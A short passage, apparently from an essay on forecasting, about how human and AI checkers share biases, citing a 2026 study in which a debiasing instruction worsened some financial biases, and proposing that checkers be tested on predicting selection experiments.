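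An AI checker may suggest the same pleasing policies that people do, because language models learn from human writing. A forecaster also can't count on a simple instruction to remove a model's biases. *CogBias* (2026) gave three models the same instruction to avoid bias. The instruction reduced biases that came from how a question was worded, but it made some biases about money worse, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

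A forecaster could test any checker, human or AI, by asking it to predict the outcome of a selection experiment it has never come across. If it predicts only gentle animals, or only cannibals, its list of policies an AI might choose is probably too narrow as well.
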